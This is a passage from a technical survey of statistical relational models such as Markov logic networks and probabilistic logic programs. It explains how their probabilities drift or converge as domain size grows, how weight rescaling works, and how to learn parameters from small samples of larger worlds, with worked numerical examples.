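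Once we code "kind" and "unkind" as numbers, ordinary logistic regression, which passes a weighted sum through the function σ, can express only one of these theories. Coding unkind friends as 0 and kind ones as 1 gives the first theory, and coding them as −1 and 1 gives the second. The coding does not affect the fit at a single size, but it determines how the threshold grows with size. If we give kind and unkind friends separate weights, the model can express all three theories, but, as in the traffic example, we cannot tell from data at a single size which one is right.

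### What the variables reveal

For larger networks, Poole and colleagues proved three propositions about when a fact's probability can reach an extreme. If the number of groundings that depend on the fact stays the same as n grows, its probability stays at least a fixed distance from both 0 and 1, because its log-odds have a fixed maximum and minimum whatever the rest of the world is like. In the holiday example with w = 1, the probability of R(a) is always between 0.5 and 0.73, though it can still drift within that range.

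We can check this by reading the rules. By their second proposition, it is enough that the fact never appears in the same rule as a property or relation with an additional variable that ranges over the growing population.

Under the third proposition, if the fact does share a rule with such a relation, and that relation occurs nowhere else, the fact's probability is either the same at every n or converges to 0 or 1. A modeller who finds neither outcome plausible needs different rules, because no choice of weights will help. Weitkämper reports that Mittal and colleagues extended this analysis in 2019 and corrected part of it, so the zero-or-one result needs some caution.

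### Drift that single probabilities conceal

The third proposition does not cover the rule "if x and y are friends and x smokes, then y smokes", because smoking appears in it twice, but the rule is simple enough to solve.

As the test for projectivity showed, at weight 1.1 a mixed pair, in which only one person smokes, has about 2/3 of the total weight of a pair who are alike. If m of the n people smoke, there are m(n − m) mixed pairs, and there are C(n,m) ways to choose the smokers. Hence

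Pr(m people smoke) ∝ C(n,m) · ρ^(m(n−m)), where ρ = (1 + e^−w)/2.

In a world where half the people smoke, the exponent is n²/4. There are at most 2ⁿ ways to choose the smokers, too few to compensate. The probability that everybody smokes or nobody does is 0.43 among three people, 0.73 among ten and 0.99 among twenty. With a weight of 0.1, this probability is 0.006 among ten people, 0.43 among a hundred and 0.99 among two hundred. A theorem of Tousinejad and Koponen implies that, for every positive weight, the probability that everybody smokes and the probability that nobody does both tend to 1/2 as the number of people grows.

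Anna's probability of smoking is exactly 1/2 however many people the model covers, because the rule treats smoking and not smoking symmetrically. Someone who checked only the probabilities of individual facts would therefore miss the model's shift from mixed groups to uniform ones as the number of people grows.

### Why a tiny weight is not a small change

A weight of zero makes all possible worlds equally probable. A weight of 0.001 gives nearly the same distribution in a small world, but Koponen proved that in large worlds a nonzero weight, however small, typically gives a substantially different one.

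Consider "friends of friends are friends" in a language whose only relation is friendship, and let friendship run in one direction, so that there are at most 2^(n²) possible worlds. The rule has n³ groundings. Koponen's argument compares two groups of worlds:

- Worlds that break more than k groundings each have a weight of at most e^(w(n³−k)), and there are at most 2^(n²) of them.
- Worlds that break no groundings each have weight e^(wn³), and there are at least 2^(cn) of them for some constant c > 0. For example, we can divide the people into two halves and allow friendships only from the first half to the second.

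If we set k = (ln 2)n²/w, the penalty on the first group cancels its advantage in numbers. The chance of more than k violations is then at most 2^(−cn).

A grounding fails when two friendships are present and the third is absent, so about one in eight fails when all worlds are equally probable. For 1,000 people, this is about 125 million violations. The upper bound is about 690,000 with weight 1, and only 69 million even with weight 0.01. As n grows, the uniform and weighted distributions put almost all their probability on different worlds, because the total penalty can grow like n³ while the logarithm of the number of worlds grows only like n².

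The theorem assumes that the rule has more variables than any relation has places, and that both satisfying and breaking the rule remain possible in typical worlds. It also assumes that enough worlds satisfy the rule completely, which excludes a rule such as "nobody is related to anybody in any way".

*Exponential random graph models with soft clique constraints* (2026) gives a sharper result for rules that penalise cliques, groups in which everyone is linked to everyone else. For any fixed clique size of three or more, the typical structure of a large graph is the same for every positive weight. If several clique sizes each have their own penalty, the smallest size determines this structure. The exact value of a positive weight learned from a small network would therefore not help predict the typical structure of a very large one.

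### More weight or more people

Raising a rule's weight makes violations rarer. Richardson and Domingos showed that, for a fixed number of entities n, the probability that nobody breaks a satisfiable rule tends to 1 as its weight grows. Koponen found that this probability tends to 0 as n grows, whatever the weight, for the rule that a person has at most Δ friends, where friendship is mutual and Δ is any fixed number.

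In the proof, we take a world in which everyone respects the limit and make one person friends with the first Δ + 2 others. The new world breaks the rule, but the number of broken groundings is bounded by a constant independent of n, so the weight falls by at most a fixed factor. Each of the n choices of person gives a different new world, and at most a fixed number of original worlds lead to the same new one. The total weight of the worlds that break the rule is therefore at least cn times that of the worlds that satisfy it, for some constant c > 0, so the probability that everyone respects the limit is at most K/n for some constant K.

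The drift can be reasonable in this case. "Nobody has more than five friends" is a much stronger claim about a city than about a family, and it probably becomes false in real populations as they grow. The drift is a problem if someone fits the weight to small groups in which nobody exceeds the limit and then expects the model to enforce the limit in a large group.

Everyone can also exceed the limit even when only a small share of groundings fail. If the limit is one friend, the rule has three variables, so 1,000 people give a billion groundings. A person with ten friends violates 90 of them. If everyone had ten friends, 90,000 groundings would fail, which is fewer than one in ten thousand.

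The proof gives no useful estimate of how soon the drift matters at the sizes people care about. For a limit of one friend and weight 1, its constants give K ≈ 67 billion, so the bound is uninformative for any human population. Counting worlds directly shows that the actual change is much faster. The probability that everyone obeys is 0.91 among three people, 0.84 among four, and below 0.02 among a hundred.

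### One property, and a limit we can calculate

Weights sometimes keep their influence. Koponen worked out the limits for languages with a single property, such as having a certain colour, and rules without "for all" or "there exists". As n grows, the proportion of coloured entities almost certainly approaches one of finitely many values, which can be found from the rules and weights using elementary calculus.

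In one example, an ordered pair of entities adds 2 to the exponent if exactly one of them is coloured, and 1 if neither is. Koponen uses powers of 2 instead of e. If a proportion α is coloured, a world has weight 2^(n²f(α)), where

f(α) = 4α(1 − α) + (1 − α)².

There are at most 2ⁿ ways to choose the coloured entities, so the factor n² in the exponent eventually dominates and the proportion of coloured entities approaches α = 1/3, where f is largest. The tendency is already visible with six entities, of which exactly two are coloured with probability 0.82.

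If we replace the weights 2 and 1 by a and b, with a greater than b, the peak moves to (a − b)/(2a − b). Weights of 3 and 1 give a proportion of 0.4, while weights of 4 and 2, or of 0.02 and 0.01, give 1/3 again. The limit therefore depends only on the ratio of the weights, and scaling both weights together changes only how quickly the model approaches it. Adding a one-variable rule to this network would not move the peak either, because the rule's total contribution grows like n rather than n².

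If every rule has only one variable, the proportion instead approaches a value that depends on the full strength of the weights, as in the example of smokers and cancer. Rules with more variables can give the proportion a distribution with several peaks. Koponen gives a pair of five-variable rules for which the coloured proportion approaches either 0.21 or 0.79, each with probability 1/2. Rules with two variables can produce two separate peaks only at 0 and 1.

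These calculations take no longer for a million entities than for ten. For general networks, however, Koponen notes that there is no known algorithm for computing the probability of an arbitrary statement in time polynomial in the sizes of the world, the network and the statement. The complete descriptions of limits cover only a single property, or one property and one two-place relation with two-variable rules. They do not cover "friends of friends are friends", which needs three variables. Koponen's general theorem bounds how often that rule fails, but it does not give the probability that Anna and Bob are friends.

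A network learned from data may contain dozens of rules that share relations and have different numbers of variables. Koponen thinks a general theory of such networks is far off and expects progress to come from studying well-chosen cases. Until then, anyone applying a learned network to a larger world can check the variables in its rules to see which facts' probabilities might drift toward 0 or 1, but will usually have to compute or simulate the network's predictions at several sizes to learn how fast they change.

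## When probabilities settle, and how rescaling rules can help

In many relational models, the probabilities differ at every finite size but approach fixed limits as the number of entities grows. Logicians proved the first general result about such limits for worlds that follow no rules, and later work extended it to large classes of directed models. However, the limits often do not depend on the model's parameters. Dividing the weights by a suitable number can restore this dependence, but it also makes the rules depend on proportions instead of counts.

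### Why large random worlds resemble one another

Suppose a separate fair coin toss decides each possible fact, so that all possible worlds with n entities are equally probable. As n grows, the probability of any first-order statement that names no particular entity then tends to either 0 or 1. First-order statements combine properties and relations using "and", "or", "not", "for all" and "there exists". In a large random world, for example, it is almost certain that everyone has a friend and that nobody is friends with everybody. Glebskii and colleagues proved this zero-one law in 1969, and Fagin proved it independently in 1976.

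The proof uses statements called extension axioms. Each one takes a number r and a pattern of relations that a newcomer could have to r people, and states that for any r people in the world, someone else fits the pattern. If friendship is always mutual, one such axiom states that any two people have a common friend. A given third person is not a common friend with probability 3/4, so the probability that none of the other n − 2 people is one is (3/4)^(n−2). There are n(n−1)/2 pairs, so the probability that at least one pair has no common friend is at most

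n(n−1)/2 · (3/4)^(n−2).

This bound is 0.14 for 30 people, 0.001 for 50 and three in a billion for 100. The number of pairs grows only like n², while the other factor shrinks exponentially. The same argument works for every r and every pattern.

If the extension axioms hold, we can remove each "for all" and "there exists" from a statement, starting with the innermost. "Some z is friends with both x and y" is true for any two people, so we can replace it with "true". "Every z is friends with x" is false for everyone, so we can replace it with "false". A statement that names no specific person reduces to "true" or "false", but "Anna smokes and has a friend" reduces to "Anna smokes", which has probability 1/2 at every size.

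The coin can be biased, as long as its bias does not change with n. If each person has about five friends regardless of the size of the world, two people in a world of 1,000 have on average only 0.025 friends in common, so the axiom about common friends fails. Convergence results that rely on these axioms therefore apply to dense relations, and most friendship networks are sparse.

### Limits for directed models

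In a directed model, facts depend on earlier facts, but a similar argument often works. Jaeger proved in 1998 that the probability of every first-order statement converges in relational Bayesian networks whose combination functions are "exponentially convergent". Weitkämper explains that such functions essentially settle on one value as they combine more influences, whatever their exact sequence. The standard example is noisy-or, which the infection rule uses and whose result approaches 1.

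Koponen (2020), in *Conditional probability logic, lifted Bayesian networks, and almost sure quantifier elimination*, also allowed rules that refer to proportions, such as "if at least 1% of the population is infected, schools close". She proved that in a large world almost every statement in this language is equivalent to one without "for all", "there exists" or proportions. The probability of the simpler statement depends only on the model's parameters, so we can calculate it without knowing n. The original zero-one law is the special case in which no relation depends on another and every probability is 1/2.

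The exceptions are statements with a threshold that equals one of finitely many critical numbers. Suppose each pupil is ill with probability 0.1, independently of the others, and the school closes if at least 11% are ill. It closes with probability 0.42 if it has 100 pupils, 0.16 if it has 1,000 and 0.0005 if it has 10,000, and this probability tends to 0 as the school grows. If the threshold is exactly 10%, the proportion of ill pupils in any large school is about equally likely to be above or below it, and Koponen's theorem does not apply. The theorem covers thresholds close to a critical number, but the probabilities then converge slowly.

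Finding the simpler statement can take much less computation than examining every possible world. If the parts of the original statement are already in a standard form, Koponen's algorithm takes time proportional to the square of the statement's length, however many entities there are. Converting them to that form can take a long time, because this is NP-hard in general.

Koponen also proved that a whole network whose rules avoid critical numbers is almost surely equivalent, in large worlds, to one whose rules contain no quantifiers or proportions. The simpler network is projective, so a model can fail the exact test for projectivity at every size and still have a projective limit.

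### What logic programs lose in the limit

Weitkämper proved a corresponding theorem for probabilistic logic programs. As the number of entities grows, every such program converges uniformly to one in which all the variables in the "if" part of a rule also appear in its conclusion, which makes the limiting program projective. Uniform convergence means that the largest difference between the probabilities the two programs assign to any event tends to zero.

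The theorem covers recursive rules, such as "x is connected to z if x is in contact with y and y is connected to z". A chain of contacts can have any length, but if each pair of people is in contact with a fixed probability, any two people in a large world almost certainly have a contact in common. Everyone is then connected to everyone else within two steps, so longer chains don't connect any more people.

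The limiting program omits the probability attached to any rule that has a variable its conclusion lacks. Under the infection rule, for example, the risk tends to 1 whether each person transmits the disease with probability 0.02 or 0.0002. But it comes within 0.01 of that limit at 229 people in the first case and at about 23,000 in the second. So we cannot tell from the limit alone whether it is a good approximation for a town of 1,000.

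The theorem also explains why every projective program is equivalent to one whose rules have no extra variables in the "if" part: two projective models with the same limit must be equal at every size. Weitkämper showed that such programs can express few of the projective models that exist. Consider a model of smoking in which every number of smokers from 0 to n is equally probable, which the philosopher Rudolf Carnap studied as a way to formalise inductive reasoning. It is projective, and it learns from observation. After we have seen k smokers among m people, the next person smokes with probability

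(k + 1) / (m + 2).

Nine smokers among ten people therefore raise this probability from 1/2 to 0.83. (Weitkämper's paper prints the denominator as m + 1, but then the first person would be certain to smoke.)

No probabilistic logic program can reproduce this model. Of the hidden random numbers that generate projective models, U, the number for the whole world, sets the overall share of smokers, which here can take any value between 0 and 1. A program has only finitely many random facts about the world as a whole, so it can choose among only finitely many shares. For example, one such fact could choose between 20% and 80% smokers, but the program would then give a share of 55% zero probability, whatever the data.

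### Dividing a weight by its connections

Jain, Barthels and Beetz proposed in 2010 that the weights in a Markov logic network should change with n, and that modellers should learn this relationship from databases of different sizes. Mittal, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2019), in *Domain-Size Aware Markov Logic Networks*, instead used a fixed formula to counter the drift of probabilities towards extremes.

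To apply it, we look at each property or relation in a rule and find the variables of the rule that it lacks. Multiplying together the numbers of entities that can replace those variables gives the number of groundings that contain one particular fact. The resulting list of numbers, one for each property or relation in the rule, is the connection vector. The rule's weight is then divided by the largest number in the list:

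P(ω) = exp( Σᵢ (wᵢ / Cᵢ) nᵢ(ω) ) / Z,

where Cᵢ is that largest number for rule i and the other symbols have the same meaning as in an ordinary Markov logic network.

| Rule | Groundings that contain one given fact | Divisor |
|---|---|---|
| Smokers get cancer | Smokes: 1; Cancer: 1 | 1 |
| If x and y are friends and x smokes, y smokes | Friends: 1; Smokes: n | n |
| Friends of friends are friends | Friends: n | n |
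| P → R(x) | P: n; R: 1 | n |
| P and Q(x) and R(x,y) | P: n²; Q: n; R: 1 | n² |

The rule P → R(x) is the holiday rule, "if today is a public holiday, x is at home", which without scaling drives the probability of a holiday to 0. If we replace w with w/n in the exact formula for this network, the probability tends instead to

1 / (1 + e^(w/2)),

which is 0.38 for w = 1 and 0.08 for w = 5. The weight now matters, so the scaling has done its job for P.

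However, scaling has also weakened the rule's effect on each person. Each person appears in only one grounding, so there was no large sum to correct, but scaling still divides that grounding's weight by n. With w = 5, someone is at home on a holiday with probability 0.993 in a world of one person, 0.62 in a world of ten and 0.51 in a world of a hundred. In *Scaling the weight parameters in Markov logic networks and relational logistic regression*, Weitkämper proved that the overall probability of R(a) tends to 1/2 whatever the weight, just as it does without scaling.

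The friendship rule has the same problem. Suppose w = 3.3, which gives the rule an effective weight of 1.1 among three people. A smoker then counts a given non-smoker as a friend with probability 0.25. Among 1,000 people, the effective weight falls to 0.0033 and this probability rises to 0.499, so smokers hardly prefer other smokers as friends. The scaling prevents the drift towards groups in which everybody or nobody smokes, and keeps the share of smokers near one half, but it does this by almost eliminating the preference the rule was meant to express.

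In Weitkämper's other example, the last rule in the table, the unscaled and scaled networks fail in opposite directions. We can read the rule as "it is festival week, x is performing, and y comes to see x". Without scaling, each spectator adds the rule's weight w to the log-odds that x performs, so if w is positive, the probability tends to 1. With scaling, each spectator adds w/n². Even if all n people came, the total would be w/n, so the probability tends to 1/2.

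Changing the divisor would not solve the problem, because no single divisor can suit two facts whose numbers of connections grow at different rates. Mittal and colleagues suggested the sum of the connection vector as an alternative to its maximum, but the sum is at least as large, so it weakens the rule at least as much. Weitkämper considers the geometric mean, which is √n for the holiday rule. This would still be too small for P and too large for R(x), though both would approach their uninformative limits more slowly.

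Koponen's more basic objection is that nobody has shown why any particular rescaling is the right one. Some networks do not need rescaling for their weights to matter. In her example of a network with one property, the proportion of coloured entities tends to 1/3 because of the ratio of the two weights. Dividing both weights by n would move the limit to about 0.415, and there is no reason in the original network to prefer that value.

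Koponen tentatively proposes that a good rescaling should give nearly the same probabilities as the original network in all sufficiently large worlds. Taken literally, this would require the rescaled network to reproduce the original's drift, which rescaling was supposed to remove. It seems more useful to require agreement at the size where the weights were learned, but any divisor can achieve that if w is adjusted to match. The choice of divisor must therefore depend on what the rule means. Scaling may still help in practice because it reduces the variance of the weights. *Understanding Domain-Size Generalization in Markov Logic Networks* (Chen et al., 2024) reports that controlling this variance improved generalization across sizes on four datasets.

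### Scaling when influence runs one way

The conflict over the divisor arises because every fact in a Markov logic rule influences every other. In a directed model, the influence runs from parents to a child, so only the child's connections matter. Weitkämper applied this idea to relational logistic regression, a directed counterpart of Markov logic that Kazemi and colleagues introduced in 2014. The model puts the properties and relations in a fixed order and gives each fact a probability σ(z), where σ is the same function as before and z is a weighted count of true groundings among its parents. The scaled version divides each count by the number of groundings that are possible for that child:

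P(Q(x)) = σ( Σᵢ wᵢ · (true groundings of ψᵢ) / (possible groundings of ψᵢ) ),

where ψᵢ is a condition on the parents. Each weight therefore multiplies a proportion. If "x is at home" depends only on whether today is a holiday, there is one possible grounding and nothing to divide by, so the rule keeps its full strength in a world of any size.

Weitkämper also gave an algorithm for computing the limit probabilities, which works through the properties and relations in order. By the law of large numbers, the proportion of people with a property approaches the probability that an arbitrary new person has it, so the algorithm substitutes this probability for the proportion. Facts about the whole world remain random however large n is, so the algorithm considers each combination of their values separately and then averages the results.

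For example, suppose that 30% of days are holidays. Each person is at home with probability 0.8 on a holiday and 0.4 on any other day. The village shop closes early with probability

σ(−6 + 10 × share of people at home).

On a holiday, the share approaches 0.8 and the shop closes early with probability σ(2) = 0.88. On other days, the share approaches 0.4 and the probability is σ(−2) = 0.12. The limit is therefore 0.3 × 0.88 + 0.7 × 0.12 = 0.35. Using the average share over all days, 0.52, would give 0.31, which is wrong because a large village almost never has about 52% of its people at home.

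We can compare this with an unscaled rule that adds 1 for each person at home. The two rules are identical for ten people.

| People | Rule with the number at home | Rule with the share at home |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.35 |

Under the unscaled rule, the shop in a large village closes early every day, and the limit would be the same if each person added 2 or 0.1 instead of 1. Under the scaled rule, the limit depends on every parameter. Any algorithm for learning or inference in the unscaled model also works for the scaled one, because at a fixed size the two models differ only in the scale of their weights.

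The scaled model is still not projective. In one of Weitkämper's examples, each person has property R with probability 1/2 and property Q with probability σ(share of people with R). The probability that Anna has both is 0.37 if she is alone and 0.34 if there is one other person. The algorithm gives a limit of 0.31. The probability falls because Anna's own R affects the share less as the population grows.

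### Models that respond to shares

Scaled logistic regression is a special case of what Weitkämper calls a functional lifted Bayesian network, in which a fact's probability depends on relative frequencies. For each relation, the modeller chooses conditions and a continuous function that turns the proportions satisfying them into a probability. The function can be an average or a bell curve that peaks when a proportion takes some ideal value. Continuous functions suit gradual influences, such as the risk from one mosquito bite, which is proportional to the share of mosquitoes that carry the disease. Koponen's threshold rules suit policies, such as closing schools when 1% of people are infected.

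Weitkämper proved that these networks also approach projective ones, provided that the functions equal 0 or 1 only when every proportion is 0 or 1. Because the functions are continuous, there are no critical numbers to avoid. In an example of Koponen's, each person is corrupt with probability 0.1, and each politician trusts society with probability 1 − 0.6 × the share of corrupt people. Because this function is linear, a politician's overall probability of trusting society is exactly 0.94 at every population size. The model is still not projective, because the share of corrupt people varies by chance in a small population and affects all politicians, making their trust slightly correlated.

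If the function also changes smoothly with its weights, the probability of an individual fact converges uniformly, which means that for any bounded range of weights and any desired accuracy, some world size is large enough for every weight in the range. Someone who is still learning the weights needs this guarantee because, without it, a size that is large enough for one candidate weight might be far too small for the next. Unscaled logistic regression lacks this property. In the simplest case, with no constant term, the limit jumps from 0 to 1 as a weight passes through zero, so the closer the weight is to zero, the larger the world must be before the limit becomes a good approximation.

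### One contagious friend, or the share who are contagious

Good behaviour in the limit is not enough reason to use proportions. Suppose Anna has ten friends, one of them contagious, and Bob has a hundred friends, ten of them contagious. If both see all their friends every day and each contagious friend transmits the disease with probability 0.1, Anna's daily risk is 0.10 and Bob's is 0.65. A model that used only the share of contagious friends would wrongly give them the same risk. But if each sees only one friend a day, chosen at random, the risk is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 for both, and a model that used the count would wrongly give them different risks. The choice between share and count therefore depends on whether the number of encounters grows with the number of friends.

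The same data can require either kind of rule, depending on the question. In Weitkämper's example about teaching, some lessons are good and others are poor. Whether a student has learned enough for the time spent in school depends on the proportion of good lessons, regardless of whether school lasted nine years or twelve. But the student's ability to read and write depends on the number of good lessons, so anyone who attends enough lessons will eventually acquire it.

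Scaling would be a mistake in a model of a crime with a single culprit. Learning that someone else is guilty should make a suspect, Joe, much less likely to be guilty, however many other people there are. Dividing that influence by the size of the population would nearly remove it. In the unscaled model, Joe also becomes less likely to be guilty as the population grows, which is sensible because more people could equally well have committed the crime. Kazemi and colleagues described the choice of population as arbitrary: it could be a neighbourhood, a city or a whole country. Weitkämper objects that the model assumes everyone in the population is equally likely to be guilty beforehand. That might limit the population to the members of a gang after a stabbing, but extend it to the whole world for online credit card fraud.

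A model can also mix the two kinds of rule. Whether a lake is polluted may depend on the proportion of its tributaries that carry polluted water and on the number of people who pollute it directly. The modeller can scale the weight for the tributaries and leave the weight for the people unchanged. In this form, the model can add the two influences but cannot multiply a count by a proportion, so it cannot express that each polluter does more harm when most of the tributaries are already polluted.

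Jain, Barthels and Beetz would use data to make the choice. This requires training worlds of several sizes, because the two kinds of rule can fit a single size equally well. Weitkämper prefers to decide from the meaning of the rule and how the data were collected. The way data are collected can make proportions the better choice even when the real influence depends on a count. Suppose inspectors observe 20 lessons at one school and 50 at another. The number of good lessons they see depends partly on how many they attended, while the proportion of good lessons estimates the quality of teaching at each school. If the schools teach about the same number of lessons in total, the proportion is the better predictor of who learns to read.

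## Learning from a small sample of a larger world

Modellers may estimate the weights of their rules from 100 members of a social network and then apply the rules to millions. They can treat the sample as a complete small world or as part of the large one. Standard learning methods treat it as complete, which can give the wrong weights even if the rules are right.

### Two likelihoods for the same data

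The usual way to estimate parameters is to choose the values that make the observed data most probable. Jaeger and Schulte distinguish two versions of this probability for a sample ω of m entities from a world of n. The sample likelihood is Pₘ(ω), the probability of ω in a world that contains only the sampled entities. The marginal likelihood is the probability of ω under Pₙ restricted to m entities.

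In the sparse network, two people are friends with probability θ/n. If we pick ten people at random from a town of 1,000 and nine of their 45 pairs are friends, the share is 0.2. The sample likelihood is highest when θ/10 = 0.2, so it gives θ = 2. The marginal likelihood is highest when θ/1,000 = 0.2, so it gives θ = 200. Since people in this model have about θ friends, the sample likelihood leads us to expect two friends per person in a town where people have about 200.

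Here we can correct the estimate by multiplying it by 100. A Markov logic network usually has no such shortcut, and computing the marginal likelihood requires summing over every way of completing the sample. With one property and one relation, a sample of two people has about 2 × 10³¹ completions in a world of ten people. Chen et al. add that n is often hard to know or guess.

If the model is projective, the two likelihoods are equal for every n, because Pₙ restricted to m entities is Pₘ. The modeller can then learn from the sample as if it were complete, though this doesn't guarantee a good estimate.

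### How people enter the sample

Even the marginal likelihood is appropriate only if the way we chose the sample gives no information about the facts we did not observe. This holds if we draw m entities uniformly at random and record all the relations among them. Researchers often use snowball sampling instead, starting with one person and adding that person's friends, then the friends' friends, and so on.

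Suppose each pair of people in a town of 1,000 are friends with probability 0.01, independently of other pairs. A random sample of 11 people contains 55 pairs and an average of 0.55 friendships, so dividing friendships by pairs gives the right probability on average. A snowball sample of the same size might consist of one person and that person's ten friends. It contains those ten friendships and an average of 0.45 more among the other 45 pairs. The same division now gives about 0.19, which is 19 times the true probability.

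This model is projective, but projectivity does not correct for how the sample was chosen. The likelihood treats the ten friendships as something we happened to find, although we sampled those ten people because of those friendships. Jaeger and Schulte consider snowball sampling and similar methods more realistic than uniform sampling, but their positive results require uniform sampling.

### One parameter for two kinds of fact

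Random sampling from a projective model can also fail, as Jaeger and Schulte show with an example. A single parameter θ is both the probability that a node is red and the probability of a link from one node to another, or to itself. All facts are independent, so the model is projective. Suppose the actual world has n nodes, half of them red, and no links.

A sample of two nodes contains two facts about colour, of which one is true on average, and four possible links, none of which exists. On average, one fact in six is true, so the average log-likelihood of such samples is highest at

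θ = 1/6.

The whole world contains n facts about colour, half of them true, and n² possible links. Its likelihood is highest at

θ = (n/2) / (n + n²) = 1 / (2(n + 1)),

which is about 0.005 for 100 nodes. More samples of two nodes would only make us more confident in 1/6.

The estimate falls between 1/2, the right value for colours, and 0, the right value for links. Links have more influence on it as the world grows, because there are two possible links per node in a sample of two and 100 per node in a world of 100. If colours and links have separate parameters, their estimates average 1/2 and 0 at every sample size.

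The general condition that prevents this problem is separability. It requires the log-likelihood to have the form

log L(θ) = Σₗ c(m,l) Σ_τ C_τ(ω) · f_τ(θₗ),

where l is the size of a small group of entities, τ runs over the possible worlds of that size, and C_τ(ω) is the number of ordered groups in the sample that match τ. The factor c(m,l) depends only on the two sizes, and the parameters θₗ for one group size must not appear in the terms for another. Random sampling preserves the average share of groups that match each τ. A change in sample size therefore multiplies the average of each term by a constant, which does not move its maximum. Because the terms have no parameters in common, we can maximize each one separately.

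Strictly, links from a node to itself then also need their own parameter, which Jaeger and Schulte do not mention. If every node is linked only to itself, half of the four possible links exist in a sample of two nodes, compared with one in n in the whole world of n nodes.

Separability describes averages over many samples, so a particular sample may still be unrepresentative. It also requires data on everything the parameters describe. Under the infection rule, each person infects each other person with probability 0.02. If we record every transmission, we can estimate this probability from the frequency of transmission in a random sample, even though the model is not projective. Suppose we instead record only who is infected, in a sample of ten people from a population of 100. About 86% of the sample will be infected. Treating those ten as a complete world gives a transmission probability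 of about 0.20, ten times too high, because the other 90 people caused most of the infections.

### Transferring proportions and recomputing weights

*Relational Marginal Problems* (Kuželka, Wang and colleagues, 2017) proposes estimating how often each rule holds in the sample, then finding the weights that make it hold as often in a world of the desired size. The paper calls these frequencies relational marginals and defines them in two ways. Suppose the rule is "if x and y are friends, y smokes", and the sample has three people. Bob is friends with both Alice and Eve, Alice and Eve are not friends, and only Alice smokes. Under the first definition, the marginal is the probability that the rule holds throughout a random group of people, here a pair. It holds throughout one of the three pairs, Alice and Eve, so the marginal is 1/3. Under the second, the marginal is the probability that the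 rule is true for a random grounding with different people for x and y. Three of the six groundings are true, so the marginal is 1/2.

Many distributions over possible worlds have the same marginals. Kuželka and colleagues choose the one with the greatest entropy, which adds the least information beyond those marginals. They prove that, under the definition with groundings, this distribution is a Markov logic network. If the new world is the same size as the sample, the network's weights are the ordinary maximum-likelihood weights.

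For example, suppose that "if x and y are friends and x smokes, then y smokes" holds for 95% of groundings with two different people. If this is the only rule, its weight must be about 1.05 in a world of three people and 0.59 in a world of ten. If we kept the weight of 1.05 for ten people, the rule would hold for 99% of groundings, because worlds where everybody or nobody smokes become more likely as the group grows.

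However, some marginals from a small world are impossible in any larger one. Kuželka and colleagues give the example of three nodes, one red, one green and one blue, with links between all of them. Every pair has two different colours and a link. With a fourth node, two nodes must share a colour or some node must have none, so no distribution over worlds of four or more nodes can have these marginals, whatever weights we choose. This problem arises only when the world grows, because marginals that are possible for n entities are also possible for fewer, as long as there are enough entities to fill the groups or the variables.

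Their solution is to copy every entity in the sample the same number of times, relate the copies as the originals were related, and calculate the marginals from the enlarged sample. Two copies of each coloured node make six nodes and 15 pairs. Twelve pairs still have different colours and a link, while the other three consist of two copies of the same node. The share falls from 1 to 0.8. In general, the adjustment changes a marginal for groups of k entities by at most

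1 − ((m − k + 1)/m)^(k−1).

For pairs, this is 1/3 in a sample of three and 0.01 in a sample of 100. A rule that had no exceptions in the sample may acquire a few. Kuželka and colleagues consider this desirable, since a rule without exceptions in a small sample may well have some elsewhere.

They also prove how accurate the estimates are for a random sample. The expected error of an adjusted marginal is at most the expression above plus

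√( (1 + 2 ln 2) / (4⌊m/k⌋) ),

where ⌊m/k⌋ is m/k rounded down. For a rule with two variables, the total is 0.12 for a sample of 100 people and 0.04 for a sample of 1,000. The size of the larger world does not appear in the bound, so 1,000 people are as informative about a country as about a city, as in an opinion poll.

A sample of 100 people contains 4,950 pairs, but the bound is only as strong as it would be with 50 independent observations, because at most 50 pairs can be chosen so that no two share a person. For a rule with three variables, the number falls to 33. This may help explain why the weights of long rules are hard to learn.

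The method requires finding weights for a world of the larger size. Chen et al. warn that this can take a prohibitive amount of computation, and they say it is unclear whether the method can be applied in practice.

### A bound that favours small weights

Chen et al. ask what can be achieved by learning only at the size of the sample. The weight of a large world is a product of contributions from groups inside the sample, groups outside it, and groups that include both sampled and unsampled entities. Only the mixed groups connect the sample with the rest of the world. If the rules have at most two variables, these groups are m(n − m) pairs, and the theorem can be written as

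Pₘ(ω) / Δ ≤ (Pₙ restricted to m entities)(ω) ≤ Δ · Pₘ(ω), with ln Δ = m(n − m) · s.

Here s is the difference between the largest and smallest amounts that the two-variable rules can add to the exponent for one pair. Longer rules add similar terms for larger groups. One-variable rules add nothing, because a single person cannot be both inside and outside the sample.

The theorem implies that the logarithm of the marginal likelihood is at least the logarithm of the sample likelihood minus ln Δ. If we make the sample likelihood high while keeping the spread s low, we raise this lower bound without having to compute the marginal likelihood. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (the average logarithm of the ratio between two distributions' probabilities) between Pₙ restricted to m entities and Pₘ is also at most ln Δ.

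As an estimate of the actual error, the bound is nearly useless at realistic sizes. For the friendship rule with weight 1.1, s is 1.1. With a sample of 20 from a world of 500,

ln Δ = 20 × 480 × 1.1 = 10,560,

so the theorem allows the probabilities to differ by a factor of e^10,560. To guarantee a factor of at most two, the weight would have to be about 0.00007. Chen et al. acknowledge that the underlying inequality is loose for almost all worlds, because the mixed groups rarely all make extreme contributions. A small spread is not necessary either. When Malhotra and Serafini's criterion is met by adding a second rule to the friendship rule, the spread is still 1.1, but the two likelihoods are equal.

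The theorem does give a reason to prefer small weights. If all the weights of rules with several variables are zero, the sample is independent of the rest of the world and the two likelihoods agree, but the model captures nothing about how people influence one another. A modeller therefore has to balance fit to the sample against consistency across sizes.

### Tests on four datasets

Chen et al. tested three ways of making this trade. L1 regularization subtracts a penalty proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values, and L2 regularization subtracts one proportional to the sum of their squares. Chen et al. applied both penalties only to rules with more than one variable. The third method was Mittal and colleagues' weight scaling, which divides the weights by a number based on the size of the larger world.

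For each dataset, the experiments used 20 training samples and five target sets of each larger size. They measured how much each method raised the log-likelihood of the target sets compared with ordinary learning.

| Dataset | Contents | Training sample | Weight scaling compared with L1 and L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friends & Smokers | Artificial population, up to 500 people | 20 people | Better |
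| IMDB | 268 film professionals, 20 films, 9 genres | 50 people | Worse |
| WebKB | Web pages of four US universities; 746 people among 989 entities | 50 people | Similar |
| Nations | 14 nations, 111 properties, 56 relations | 5 nations | Worse |

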